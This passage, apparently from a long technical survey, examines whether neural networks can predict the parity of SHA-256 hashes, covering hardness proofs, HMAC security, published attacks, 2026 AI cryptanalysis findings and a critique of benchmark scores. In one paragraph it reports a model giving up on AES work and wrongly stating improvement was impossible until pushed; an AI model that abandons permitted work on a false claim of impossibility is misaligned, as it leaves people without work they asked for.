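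Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, closed this gap for one kind of training. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained from random Gaussian weights with a little Gaussian noise added at each step. The loss was the negative correlation between output and label, so it is 0 for an uninformative network and −1 for the exact parity. A network with one more hidden unit than the parity has positions can reach −1. They proved that training nevertheless leaves the loss exponentially close to 0, unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in the number of positions.

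Their proof averages over the network's weights instead of over targets. The gradient for one hidden unit depends on the correlation between the parity and a threshold function, which is 1 when a weighted sum of the input bits is positive and 0 otherwise. For a parity of s positions and random Gaussian weights, the average square of this correlation is less than

6e^(−s/4).

For 100 positions, the typical correlation is thus below 10⁻⁵. It can be far larger for special weights, on the order of 1/√s when they are all equal, but random weights are almost never close to these. Because the gradient is so small for nearly all weights, the added noise dominates it. The weights then move at random and are unlikely to reach a region where the gradient would help.

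The theorem's constants are large. For a network of 1,001 hidden units trained on the parity of all 1,000 bits, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 for both the starting weights and the noise, it guarantees that the loss stays within 10⁻²⁴ of 0 for about 215,000 steps. At 100 bits, its conditions are so strict that it rules out almost nothing at ordinary settings.

The choice of network also matters. Shoshani and Shamir report that Abbe and Enric Boix-Adsera proved in 2022 that some networks with a bump-shaped activation function and whole-number starting weights can learn parities weakly. For the more usual squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir proved failure only for a single ReLU unit. They conjecture that learning parities by gradient descent is hard for an extremely broad class of networks, but whether this is true for ordinary SGD remains open.

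### The parity bit of the discrete logarithm

*Intractability of Learning the Discrete Logarithm with Gradient-Based Methods* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) applies the gradient argument to the parity of the discrete logarithm, a function from cryptography. In a group with a prime number p of elements, the discrete logarithm of x to the base a is the number of copies of a that combine to give x. The label is 0 if this number is even and 1 if it is odd. In the numbers modulo 11 under addition, for example, the logarithm of 5 to the base 2 is 8, because eight 2s make 16, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. Since 8 is even, the label is 0.

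Each base gives a different target function. These functions are not exactly uncorrelated, but Takhanov and colleagues proved that their average squared correlation is at most about (ln p)²/p. With a generalization of Bessel's inequality, they showed that the part of the gradient that depends on the base has an average squared size of at most a constant times

G² ln(p)/√p.

Ignoring the constant, the signal for a 100-bit p is at most about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ relative to G, almost the same limit as for 10 positions among 100. In tests with primes between 300 and 3,000, the signal shrank faster than the formula requires, so the true bound is probably smaller.

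They also trained networks with 1,000 units in each hidden layer on numbers modulo p under addition. Each run used 5,000 labelled examples, 70% of them for training, and lasted 2,000 passes through the data. Success became less likely as p got longer.

The theorem holds whether or not discrete logarithms are hard to compute. It covers groups where they are believed to be hard, such as those of elliptic curves, and also addition modulo p, where anyone who knows the base can compute them quickly. (The learner doesn't know the base, so an easy logarithm doesn't by itself make the labels easy to predict.) A weak gradient signal is therefore no evidence that a function is cryptographically strong.

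Takhanov and colleagues overstate their result when they describe it as provable security against gradient-based attacks for cryptosystems based on discrete logarithms. Their theorem averages over bases that the learner doesn't know, but in practice the base is public, so an attacker faces one fixed function and can produce any number of labelled examples.

### What applies to SHA-256 parity

SHA-256 parity raises the same problem because it is also one fixed, public function. Neither the count of candidates nor the fixed-parity theorem applies to it, because it isn't a parity of input bits and there is no formula for its correlation with a threshold function.

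Hashing a secret key together with each input gives a family of functions, one for each key. Suppose the resulting labels form a weak pseudorandom function, and write them as +1 and −1. The cross-predictability is then the average of F(x)F(x′)F′(x)F′(x′) over two random keys and two random inputs. A distinguisher can estimate this by picking the second key and requesting the unknown function's labels on x and x′. For a truly random function the average is 2⁻ⁿ, so for the keyed family it must also be negligible. Abbe and Sandon's theorem therefore applies to noisy gradient descent on these labels, but it adds nothing here because the pseudorandomness assumption already rules out every efficient learner.

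The other approach keeps SHA-256 fixed and considers the functions that a network computes at the start of training. If the labels of all 2¹⁰⁰ strings behaved like coin tosses, their correlation with any function chosen in advance would typically be about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. The largest correlation among a trillion such functions would be only seven or eight times that. A randomly initialized network would have no usable signal, just as with a hidden parity of 100 bits. Abbe and Sandon propose more generally that the average squared correlation between a fixed target and a random network determines whether training can succeed.

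These proofs only require the labels to be nearly uncorrelated with the functions that a network computes early in training. The parity of the input bits meets that condition even though it is easy to predict. Gradient training would therefore probably score about 50% on SHA-256 parity even if the hash had a hidden structure that another method could exploit.

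## What supports the assumption for SHA-256 itself

SHA-256 has no secret key. A learner with the function built in predicts its parity with 100% accuracy, so no theorem can show that every efficient learner fails. The expectation of 50% rests on an assumption about keyed versions of SHA-256 and on more than twenty years of attempts to find patterns in the hash.

### A claim about what people know

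Cryptographers have the same difficulty with collisions. There are far more possible messages than hashes, so at least two messages must share a hash, and a program that just prints those two finds a collision instantly. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) concludes that "collision resistant" means that no efficient program that outputs a collision is "known to man", not that no such program exists.

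A statement about human knowledge is hard to put into a theorem. Rogaway's solution is to give explicit instructions, as part of the proof, for turning any method of breaking a system that uses the hash into a method of finding collisions. If nobody knows how to find collisions, nobody knows how to break the system. The proof that a learner can be turned into a distinguisher already has this form, since it gives the conversion in three steps.

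The parity task needs a further restriction. Nobody can write the program that prints a SHA-256 collision, but anyone can write the program that computes the parity. So the claim has to be that nobody knows a method that predicts the labels from examples *without* having SHA-256, or a description of it, built in. (A language model may have learned such a description from its training text, which complicates experiments.)

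### Hiding the starting value

Replacing SHA-256's fixed 256-bit starting value with a random secret one makes this restriction more precise. The hash then becomes a keyed family of 2²⁵⁶ functions, one of which is SHA-256 itself. The learner can know everything except the secret value, including the 64 rounds, their constants and the fact that the label is a parity.

A string of 100 raw bits fits into one block, so SHA-256 runs its central routine, the *compression function*, once. This function takes a 256-bit starting value and a 512-bit block and returns 256 bits. Cryptographers usually assume that the compression function is a pseudorandom function of the block when the starting value is secret. If so, no efficient learner can predict the parity of its output.

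The same holds if the string is encoded as 100 text characters, which take two blocks. The compression function runs twice, and the first result is the starting value for the second run. *New Proofs for NMAC and HMAC* (Bellare, 2006) cites a proof that such a chain is still pseudorandom as long as no message is the beginning of another. Different strings of equal length always meet that condition.

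If no feasible test can tell the compression function from a random one with an advantage above 2⁻⁴⁰, then any given learner can reach 55% accuracy on at most about one starting value in a trillion. A learner could succeed on real SHA-256 only if the published starting value happened to be one of those exceptions, or if its designer had built it around that value.

This is still not a proof, because NIST didn't draw the starting value at random. For this reason, Rogaway objects to treating a fixed hash function as a random member of a family. However, he thinks a method for finding collisions in SHA-1, the predecessor of SHA-256, would probably work for other starting values too. It is reasonable to expect a learner that finds patterns in SHA-256 from examples to work for other starting values as well, but nobody has proved it.

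### HMAC

The standard way to use a hash function with a secret key is HMAC, which is part of the protocols that secure web traffic and remote logins. For a message M and a hash function H, it computes

H(K_out ‖ H(K_in ‖ M)),

where ‖ joins two strings and both keys come from one secret key. Hashing only once would be unsafe when messages vary in length. Anyone who knew the hash of the key and one message could compute the hash of the key and certain longer messages, without knowing the key.

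Bellare proved that this double construction is a pseudorandom function if the compression function is one. He first showed that two messages chosen in advance almost never have the same inner hash. The outer hash therefore receives a different input for each message, and a pseudorandom function's outputs on different inputs look like independent random strings.

The proof must allow for a repeat between any two messages. A learner's 100,000 examples and one test string form about five billion pairs. For one-block messages, the bound on a distinguisher's advantage against the whole construction is about ten billion times the largest advantage against the compression function. If the advantage against the compression function is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound is below 10⁻²⁰, which is too small for any experiment to detect.

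Strictly, this theorem is about a version of HMAC with two independent keys. HMAC itself derives both keys from a single key and feeds them in as message blocks, so its proof also assumes that the compression function is pseudorandom when keyed through its message block, even under two related keys.

An older proof for HMAC had also assumed that collisions are hard to find under a hidden key. Attacks on two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, refuted that assumption for both, yet nobody found a corresponding attack on HMAC. Bellare's proof helps explain why, because it does not need that assumption. When he revised the paper in 2014, no known attack contradicted the pseudorandomness of the compression function in either MD5 or SHA-1. Finding a collision in full SHA-256 would not by itself make the parity predictable.

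### Why collision resistance is not enough

The hash G in the first section resists collisions, but its extra bit makes its parity always even. Replacing the last bit of each SHA-256 hash with the XOR of the other 255 bits creates the same flaw without making the hash longer. This XOR is 1 if the 255 bits contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise.

The SHA-256 hash of the empty message, for example, has 123 ones and ends in the hexadecimal digit 5, or 0101. The first 255 bits contain an even number of ones, 122, so the new last bit is 0. This changes the final digit to 4 and makes the parity even. The hash of "abc" already has an even number of ones, so it stays the same.

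Two messages collide under the modified hash exactly when the first 255 bits of their SHA-256 hashes agree. Finding such a pair by brute force takes about 2¹²⁷·⁵ attempts, compared with 2¹²⁸ for SHA-256, and no known method is much faster. If the remaining bit behaves like a coin toss, about half of such pairs would also collide under SHA-256 itself. The modified hash should therefore resist collisions almost as well as the original.

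The expectation for the parity task thus depends on a stronger belief, that SHA-256's output looks random. Cryptographers often treat the hash as a random oracle and prove many systems secure on that basis. SHA-256 is known to differ from a random oracle in one respect: anyone who knows a message's hash and length can compute the hash of some longer messages. This doesn't help a learner in the parity task, where all strings have the same length and each label gives only one bit of information about the hash. The task needs only the narrower assumption that, for random strings of one length, the parity looks like a coin toss to anyone who doesn't compute the hash.

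### The published attacks on SHA-256

Cryptanalysts usually measure progress against a hash function by attacking versions with fewer rounds, also called steps. In November 2008, the best results in ehash's online catalog of attacks, *SHA-256/224* (2008), were collisions for 21 of the 64 rounds and other non-random behavior for 25. *Practical Collision on SHA-512* (Li, 2025) lists practical collision attacks on 27 rounds in 2011, 28 in 2013 and 31 in 2024. The 31-round collision took 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads, according to *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256*.

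Collision attacks on SHA-256 advanced faster in 2026. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extended theoretical attacks to 37 rounds, after more than a decade in which nobody had got past 31. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended practical attacks to 35. Later work reached 38 rounds with an estimated 2¹⁰⁴·³ steps, or about 800,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps per second. It also reduced the estimate for 36 rounds to 2⁵⁸·¹ steps, few enough to find an actual collision.

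The table lists the results that reach the most rounds for each kind of attack. In some of them, the attacker may choose the starting value, which is fixed in real SHA-256. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024) announced the 39-round collision of this type.

| Result | Rounds (of 64) | Year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, practical | 35 | 2026 | Feasible |
| Collision, theoretical | 38 | 2026 | 2¹⁰⁴·³, against 2¹²⁸ by brute force |
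| Collision, chosen starting value | 39 | 2024 | Feasible |
| Preimage | 45 | Improved in 2026 | Far from feasible |
| Preimage, chosen starting value | 52 | 2012 | 2²⁵⁵, against 2²⁵⁶ by brute force |
| Non-random behavior of the compression function | At least 46 | 2011 | Feasible |

No published attack of any kind covers all 64 rounds, and NIST still recommends SHA-256 and its relatives alongside the newer SHA-3 family.

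These attackers choose their own messages and see all 256 bits of each hash, and some also choose the starting value. The learner in the parity task gets only random strings and one bit for each. A collision attack on 38 rounds is therefore no evidence that anyone could predict the parity of a 38-round hash from random examples.

Failed attacks on SHA-256 are limited evidence that its parity is unpredictable, because most published work aims at collisions and preimages, and hardly any at predicting the parity. However, researchers have also looked for non-random behavior in general, and a working parity predictor would be a remarkable example of it. Anyone can also test a particular predictor by computing hashes. On a trillion random strings, an advantage of one in a million would be two standard errors above chance. Such tests can't rule out predictors that nobody has tried.

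The number of failed attempts is unknown. Aumasson (2026) writes in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that designs of this type have received thousands of hours of scrutiny, most of it unsuccessful and so unpublished. The published papers therefore understate the effort, and they would also omit any successes kept secret.

A long pause in progress also doesn't mean that attacks have reached their limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute the halt at 31 rounds to a lack of certain building blocks, which researchers had until then constructed by hand. Once researchers had new ones, the record rose by seven rounds within a year. The best collision attack still leaves 26 rounds uncovered, and no one can reliably predict how many of them future attacks will cover.

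### What AI systems added in 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to find new attacks themselves. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* presented two main results by its model Claude Mythos Preview, each of which cost about $100,000 in computing. One is an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the estimated work needed to recover the secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years in a NIST competition without finding this attack, which the model found in about 60 hours.

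The other result is an attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, reduced from ten rounds to seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack, but it still requires the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ messages that the attacker chooses, and it doesn't affect full AES.

The cryptographer Matthew Green considers the HAWK attack much more significant. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), he points out that it used well-known mathematical tools nobody had applied thoroughly enough. He expects AI to make more progress on public-key systems such as HAWK, which need a neat mathematical structure, than on ciphers like AES, which are deliberately designed to be messy. Aumasson, who co-designed the BLAKE family of hash functions, makes the same argument about hashes, which combine XOR with ordinary addition so that each operation destroys the regularities the other would preserve.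 SHA-256 also mixes its bits this way.

One of Anthropic's smaller results is a reason for caution. The cipher LEA uses additions, rotations and XORs, much as SHA-256 does. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Claude Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and runs in under an hour. This attack doesn't affect the full cipher, but it shows that the best published attack on a design less studied than SHA-256 was evidently far from the best possible.

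Anthropic reported no result on SHA-256. The closest result improved attacks on SHA-1 by less than a factor of ten. This is weak evidence for the assumption, partly because the model may not have searched very hard. On AES, it at first made no serious attempt and responded that improving on known attacks was impossible. It made progress only after a researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas.

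Models have also found flaws in less prominent designs. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that models working on its set of test problems, CryptanalysisBench, discovered a new attack on SpoC and an error in the security proof of KINDI, both of which are encryption schemes rather than hash functions.

The most serious findings of the year are still secret. On December 2, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They said the findings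 were unrelated to Anthropic's November papers on lattices.

The two companies did not name the affected algorithms. NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, but *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) notes that it didn't name any affected algorithms either. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the algorithms that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators to look for with those it still accepted, and inferred that the weakness is probably in 256-bit elliptic curves, which are used for key exchange and signatures. The official advice to move to post-quantum algorithms fits this reading, because they replace public-key systems but would leave SHA-256 in place in much of the software that uses it.

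As of early December 2026, nothing public suggests a weakness in full SHA-256. But if Valsorda is right, the episode shows how misleading a record of failed attempts can be. P-256, one of the curves he names, became a US standard at about the same time as SHA-256 and is also used across the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they found "have always existed", so years of public research had missed them. SHA-256 lacks the kind of mathematical structure that elliptic curves have, which is a reason to expect it to resist attacks better but doesn't guarantee that it will.

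In the future, the lack of any published pattern in SHA-256 may be weaker evidence that none exists. Soghoian cites a December 6 Reuters report that the NSA had already stopped the laboratories' cryptography research and had proposed that any further work require security clearances and give the agency a "first look" at the findings. Under such rules, an AI system could find a pattern in SHA-256 without the public learning of it.

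## Experiments on SHA-256 parity

The benchmark that Singhal and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 appears to be the only published experiment on SHA-256 parity itself. They reported 25 scores on the task, nearly all from different models or methods, and none was convincingly above 50%. An earlier version of the paper, *LLM-ERM* (Singhal, Malach and colleagues, 2025), had already reported near-chance results for trained networks and for its own method. These results agree with the theory, but they are weaker evidence of cryptographic hardness than they look, because most of the same methods also failed on problems that have fast solutions.

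### The benchmark and its method

Four of the thirteen tasks are parities of input bits: all 100, the first half, 3 random positions and 10 random positions. Two more test whether a fixed pattern, such as 10101010, occurs anywhere in the string. Another five test whether a string is a palindrome, whether a string with two kinds of brackets is balanced, whether a 100-digit number is prime, whether the number plus 47 is prime, and whether a graph has many separate pieces. The last two are the parity of a string after one step of a cellular automaton and SHA-256 parity.

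Each method used half of its 200 labelled examples for training and half for validation, which here means choosing between candidate predictors. The method that Singhal and colleagues propose, LLM-PV ("propose and verify"), uses a large language model to guess the rule as a program:

1. It puts the training examples into a prompt and asks for a concise Python function that fits them.
2. It repeats the request up to five times.
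3. It discards duplicates and programs that don't run, and tries the rest on the validation examples.
4. It keeps the program with the fewest validation errors.

The language model does not receive the validation results, so each proposal is a fresh attempt. The best of five programs that guess at random would get about 56 of the 100 validation examples right on average, so the final score has to come from separate test strings.

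Singhal and colleagues prove a guarantee for this procedure. Let p be the probability that a single proposal has an error of at most ε, and let m be the number of validation examples. If the number of proposals k is large enough for the given p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen program's error is at most

ε + 2√(ln(4k/δ) / 2m).

With five proposals and δ = 5%, p must be at least 52% to be "large enough". With 100 validation examples, the second term is 0.35, so the guarantee is very loose. A perfect validation score is much better evidence, because a program that is wrong on 5% of inputs would pass all 100 examples only about 0.6% of the time.

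The best results came from GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model since superseded, when it could also run code while working on a proposal. It scored 100% on ten tasks, 96.9% on the graph task, 80.6% on the shifted primes and 50.1% on SHA-256 parity. Without code, the same model scored 100% only on the parity of all the bits, and it scored 50.4% on the parity of 10 unknown positions.

Solving the 10-position task takes Gaussian elimination on 100 equations in 100 unknowns, which few models could do reliably without running code. In its logged reasoning, the model started with simple rules and then moved to linear algebra modulo 2. The training examples nearly determine the rule, because that many random equations leave only about two candidates on average.

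### Reading the SHA-256 scores

The table compares scores on SHA-256 parity and the 10-position parity. The classical methods are XGBoost and random forests (which both combine many decision trees), support vector machines, and a genetic algorithm that evolves Boolean expressions. TabPFN is a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables. The two agents, MLAgentBench and AIDE-ML, use GPT-5-Thinking to write and run ordinary machine learning code.

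| Method | Scores | Test strings | SHA-256 parity (%) | 10-position parity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical methods | 4 | 10,000 | 49.0–50.6 | 48.9–54.0 |
| TabPFN | 1 | 10,000 | 50.6 | 50.5 |
| Language models trained from scratch | 3 | 10,000 | 49.8–51.0 | 50.3–51.3 |
| Fine-tuned language models | 3 | 10,000 | 49.7–51.2 | 50.4–50.7 |
| Prompting for labels | 6 | 100 | 44.0–54.0 | 44.0–79.0 |
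| Machine learning agents | 2 | 10,000 | 49.9–50.8 | 49.2–50.1 |
| LLM-PV without code | 4 | 10,000 | 49.7–51.5 | 50.2–51.6 |
| LLM-PV with code | 2 | 10,000 | 50.1–50.3 | 100 |

Singhal and colleagues describe prompting as the best performer on SHA-256 parity because one prompted model, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, scored 54%. But on 100 test strings, that is less than one standard error above chance, and random guessing would score at least as high about one time in four. The best score among six random guessers would average about 56%. The six prompted models got 290 of their 600 answers right, or 48.3%. The test was probably small because of the time it took to run. GPT-5-Thinking took 54 seconds per answer, so 10,000 answers would have taken it about 150 hours.

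The fine-tuned models have a different problem, which is that Singhal and colleagues tried 72 combinations of batch size, learning rate and number of trained layers, and chose the one with the best *test* performance. If 72 methods all guessed independently on 10,000 strings, the best would score about 51.2% on average, the same as the highest fine-tuned score. But the lowest fine-tuned score, 49.7%, is far too low to be the best of 72 guessers, so the settings for at least that model can't have been chosen for their results on SHA-256 parity.

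The most striking score, 51.5% from LLM-PV with DeepSeek-Coder-33B, is three standard errors above chance. But the column contains 19 scores, each measured on 10,000 strings. If every method were guessing, about one such column in twenty would still include a score at least that far from 50% in either direction.

The 19 scores also average 50.3%, which is 2.6 standard errors above chance if they are independent. Without the three fine-tuned models, the average is 50.2%, about two standard errors above chance. A true accuracy of 50.2% would be a major discovery about SHA-256, so it would be worth testing the predictors that need less compute on a million new strings, where a 0.2-point advantage would be four standard errors. LLM-PV's chosen programs are especially easy to test this way because they run without a language model.

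Some of the benchmark's scores also seem less precise than 10,000 test strings would make them. With that many, the genetic algorithm's 54% on the 10-position parity would be eight standard errors above chance. But a Boolean expression can do better than guessing on that task only if it depends on all ten positions, and 100 examples give the algorithm almost no guidance in finding one. MLAgentBench scored between 31.6% and 33.4% on five balanced tasks, more than 30 standard errors below chance, so reversing its answers would have given about 67%. Perhaps some tests were smaller than stated, or missing answers were counted as wrong. Either way, differences of a point or so in the SHA-256 column shouldn't be taken seriously.

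### Most methods failed on ordinary parity too

Of the 25 scores on the 10-position parity, 22 were between 44% and 54%. Those 22 methods did poorly even though the problem has a fast solution, so they would probably have failed on SHA-256 parity even if the hash were badly flawed. Only three methods solved the 10-position parity or made clear progress on it: LLM-PV with GPT-5-Thinking and code, LLM-PV with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and code, and GPT-5-Thinking prompted for labels with tools. Therefore, only these three methods' failures on SHA-256 parity are good evidence that it is hard to learn.

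A shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the others. There are only 161,700 ways to choose 3 positions out of 100, so trying every combination would normally identify the right one from about 25 examples. Every classical method and every trained or fine-tuned network still scored below 55% on that task.

The cellular automaton task is the closest comparison in the benchmark, because it also scrambles the input before taking a parity. Each bit becomes the XOR of its left neighbor with the OR of itself and its right neighbor, where positions beyond the ends count as 0. The label is the parity of the new string. For example, 0110 becomes 1101, which has three ones, so its label is 1.

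This rule looks complicated, but some algebra reduces it to

(number of blocks of consecutive ones + first bit + last bit) mod 2.

The string 0110 has one block and two zeros at its ends, which again gives 1. GPT-5-Thinking found a rule of this kind. According to its logged reasoning, it first tried a linear rule, which failed, and then searched features such as the end bits and the number of changes between 0 and 1. LLM-PV scored 100% on the task with GPT-5-Thinking and 52.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other methods all stayed near chance.

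Singhal and colleagues tested whether more data would help on other tasks, but not on SHA-256 parity. They used BLOOM-75M, a language model with 75 million parameters, which failed on the 10-position parity after 100,000 examples, as described earlier. They also trained it on 100,000 examples each of the cellular automaton and prime number tasks. At an input length of 100, it again scored 100% on the training examples, but only 50.4% on new cellular automaton examples and about 60% on new prime number examples.

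This training could work on shorter inputs. With 20-bit strings, BLOOM-75M scored 99.9% on the cellular automaton task, even though 100,000 random examples cover less than a tenth of all such strings. It scored 53.9% on the 10-position parity, close to the 54.5% that a learner would get by memorizing its training examples and guessing the rest. At 25 bits, both scores were near 50%.

Their comparisons of input lengths and of differently worded prompts also omit SHA-256 parity. The published evidence on it covers 200 examples at one input length. A run with 100,000 examples would be easy to add.

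### Why knowing SHA-256 did not help

Language models are trained on text that describes SHA-256, so they could write the short Python program described in the first section. A few dozen examples would be enough to confirm that the program is right, because a wrong program whose answers are unrelated to the labels would match all of 40 labels with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

In the blog post *Revisiting ERM in the LLM Era*, Galanti (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, writes that LLM-PV fails when the target has no short program that the method can exploit, or when the language model gives almost no weight to useful candidates. Galanti presents SHA-256 parity as confirmation of this. The second condition fits this case much better than the first, which is misleading here because a short program computes SHA-256 parity exactly.

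The prompt describes the inputs as binary vectors and asks for a "direct logical or mathematical representation" of the target. It doesn't mention hashes, and the labels don't suggest one. If SHA-256 behaves as expected, its labels look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't compute the hash, as do labels from any other good hash function. A model can find that no simple rule fits the labels, but that doesn't distinguish them from random ones.

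A nearly correct program for SHA-256 parity also should score no better than chance. If it gets one constant wrong, leaves out the last round or encodes the string differently, it should score 50%, the same as a program that has nothing to do with hashing. On the prime number task, by contrast, partial solutions raise the score. A program that only rejects multiples of 3 scores about 67%, and one that also rejects multiples of 7 scores about 71%. GPT-5-Thinking's logged reasoning goes through similar steps, from rules about digits to remainders and finally to the Miller–Rabin test, a standard method for recognizing primes.

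Models can solve some tasks even when part of the solution predicts the label no better than chance. In the cellular automaton task, the parity of the number of blocks matches the label on only half of all strings, and the end bits alone do no better. But once a model has the right candidate features, it can find the combination that fits by ruling out the others. Nobody knows a manageable list of features that would make this possible for SHA-256.

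The guarantee for LLM-PV requires about 3.7/p proposals for a 95% chance of success, where p is the probability that a single proposal is the right program. If a language model proposed the right program once in a million attempts, LLM-PV would need 3.7 million proposals instead of five. A hint that the labels came from a public hash function would greatly increase p, because the model could then try the common hash functions and encodings. But success with such a hint would show that the model had recognized a function it already knew, not that it had found a pattern in SHA-256.

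### Networks and SHA-256 with fewer rounds

Other experiments have trained networks on weakened versions of the hash, though on different tasks. Goncharov (2019), in *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds*, trained networks to take a hash and produce a message with that hash. With ordinary bits, gradient descent has no usable gradient, because a small change in a network's weights either leaves the hash of its output unchanged or changes it abruptly. So Goncharov let bits take any value between 0 and 1 and replaced each operation in the hash with a smooth version.

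The table compares the average number of wrong bits, over 1,024 test hashes, in the hash of the network's message and in the hash of a random message.

| Rounds of SHA-256 | Message length | Wrong bits, network | Wrong bits, random message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 bits | 6 | 32 |
| 2 | 64 bits | 41 | 64 |
| 4 | 128 bits | 110 | 128 |

After four rounds the network still matched 57% of the hash bits, compared with 50% for random messages. But it had more help than a learner in the parity task, because its training included the formula for the hash. Goncharov did not claim the method had practical value as an attack.

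The main obstacle was ordinary addition, where a carry can affect many later bits. For two rounds of SHA-1, the networks got 13 bits wrong on average. When Goncharov replaced every addition with XOR, the networks inverted all the test hashes exactly. Another problem was that the smooth bits drifted towards one half as the operations accumulated. After 20 of SHA-1's 80 rounds, moving one message bit from 0 to 10⁻¹² turned an output bit into 0.5, so the training had no usable signal.

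In a student project, *Using Neural Network Chains to Launch a Preimage Attack on Reduced-Round SHA-1* (undated), Dong trained separate networks to reverse individual rounds of SHA-1, hoping to link them. Accuracy stayed at 0 whatever the settings. Guessing gets about half of the individual bits right, so this figure must count only complete answers, and it can't show whether the networks learned anything about single bits.

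The most careful study of this kind is *Round-Reduced SHA-256 Learnability* (Sheppard, 2026), a dataset of results by a single independent author. Sheppard trained a small network to distinguish SHA-256 with fewer rounds from full SHA-256, given one hash at a time. The network was right almost every time for one, two and three rounds, but scored about 50% from four rounds on. The drop came at the same place in all five runs, three with 200,000 examples and two with 500,000.

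Of the 55 results for four or more rounds, one was above chance by the usual 95% standard, at 50.57% for six rounds. Sheppard attributed it to luck, which is reasonable because one or two such results would be expected among 55.

The design of SHA-256 explains why the drop comes at four rounds. Each round computes new values for two of the eight registers and shifts existing values into the other six. After three rounds, two registers still hold fixed starting values, so 64 of the 256 hash bits are the same for every message, and a network only has to learn those constants. This matches Goncharov's figures, in which random messages get 32 hash bits wrong after one round, because only 64 bits depend on the message, and 128 after four rounds, when all 256 do.

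A four-round hash is still far from random. It depends on only 128 bits of the message, so at most one in 2¹²⁸ of all 256-bit strings can occur. Cryptanalysts have produced a collision for a 31-round version. The score of 50% at four rounds therefore reflects the limits of this small network and doesn't establish how many rounds make SHA-256 unpredictable.

Sheppard also compared full SHA-256 with random bits. In the largest run, with 4 million examples, the network scored 50.006% on 800,000 test examples, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.90% to 50.12%. An advantage much larger than 0.1 percentage points would have been detectable. In three smaller runs, the network and a simple linear model both scored between 49.9% and 50.1%.

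These networks were given only hashes, not the messages, so the experiment doesn't test whether anyone can predict a hash's parity from its input. A function that returns a random 256-bit input unchanged has perfectly random outputs, yet their parity is trivial to predict from the input.

Sheppard accepted a negative result only if two controls worked. The same setup had to succeed on a version with few rounds, which shows that the network could learn something, and it had to score at chance when both classes were random. In a side experiment, Sheppard repeatedly fed a shortened hash back into the hash function, which eventually makes the sequence enter a loop. A network was trained to predict from the starting value how long this would take, with the answers sorted into four groups. It scored 35.4%, apparently well above the 25% expected from guessing. An early version of the analysis reported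 this as a real pattern, but a control similar to those above showed that it was not.

Sheppard then shuffled the labels, so that they had no connection with the starting values, and retrained the network. It scored 35.4% again. The four groups were not equally large, and the network had learned only to choose the largest one.

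## Weaker functions and richer training data that models do learn from

Neural networks can learn to predict some functions whose outputs look random, including simple random number generators and ciphers with most of their rounds removed. They can also learn complicated computations if the training examples show the intermediate steps. These successes don't contradict the hardness results, which apply to learners that see only the inputs and outputs of full-strength pseudorandom functions.

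### Random number generators

Simulations, games and statistical software mostly use fast generators that were never meant to withstand an attacker. The linear congruential generator is among the oldest. It computes each number from the previous one by the formula

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m.

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a starting value of 1, the sequence begins 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0. The numbers alternate between odd and even, and their remainders modulo 4 repeat every four steps (1, 0, 3, 2), even though the sequence looks irregular. When m is a power of two and the sequence runs through all m values, the kth lowest bit repeats every 2ᵏ steps.

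Transformers can learn these patterns without being given the formula. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained two-layer models on sequences with 1,024 different multipliers a and 1,024 increments c, then tested them on unseen values of a and c. For moduli up to 2³², the models reached 100% accuracy when given enough of a sequence. Multiplying the modulus by 16 roughly doubled the length they needed.

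Tao and colleagues also worked out how a one-layer model predicted the numbers for m = 2,048. The model goes back by the largest power of two that fits in the sequence so far, copies the low bits that must have repeated, and uses other earlier numbers to fill in the high bits. Its accuracy therefore jumps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The task was harder when the modulus was also new to the model. A six-layer model trained on 32,768 moduli could handle new ones up to 65,536, but only 60% accuracy was required to count as success.

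Algebra requires much less data: someone who knows the formula and the modulus needs only three numbers. In the example, the first three numbers differ by 7 and then by 3, so 7a must leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 16. Only a = 5 works, and c follows from it.

Permuted congruential generators (PCGs) hide this structure better. They update a hidden number with the same formula, but output only part of it, scrambled by shifts, XORs and a rotation. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) first trained models on generators with a 16-bit hidden number and 8-bit outputs. Models trained on one type of generator were almost always right after reading 128 outputs. A single model trained on several types at once exceeded 90% accuracy after 512.

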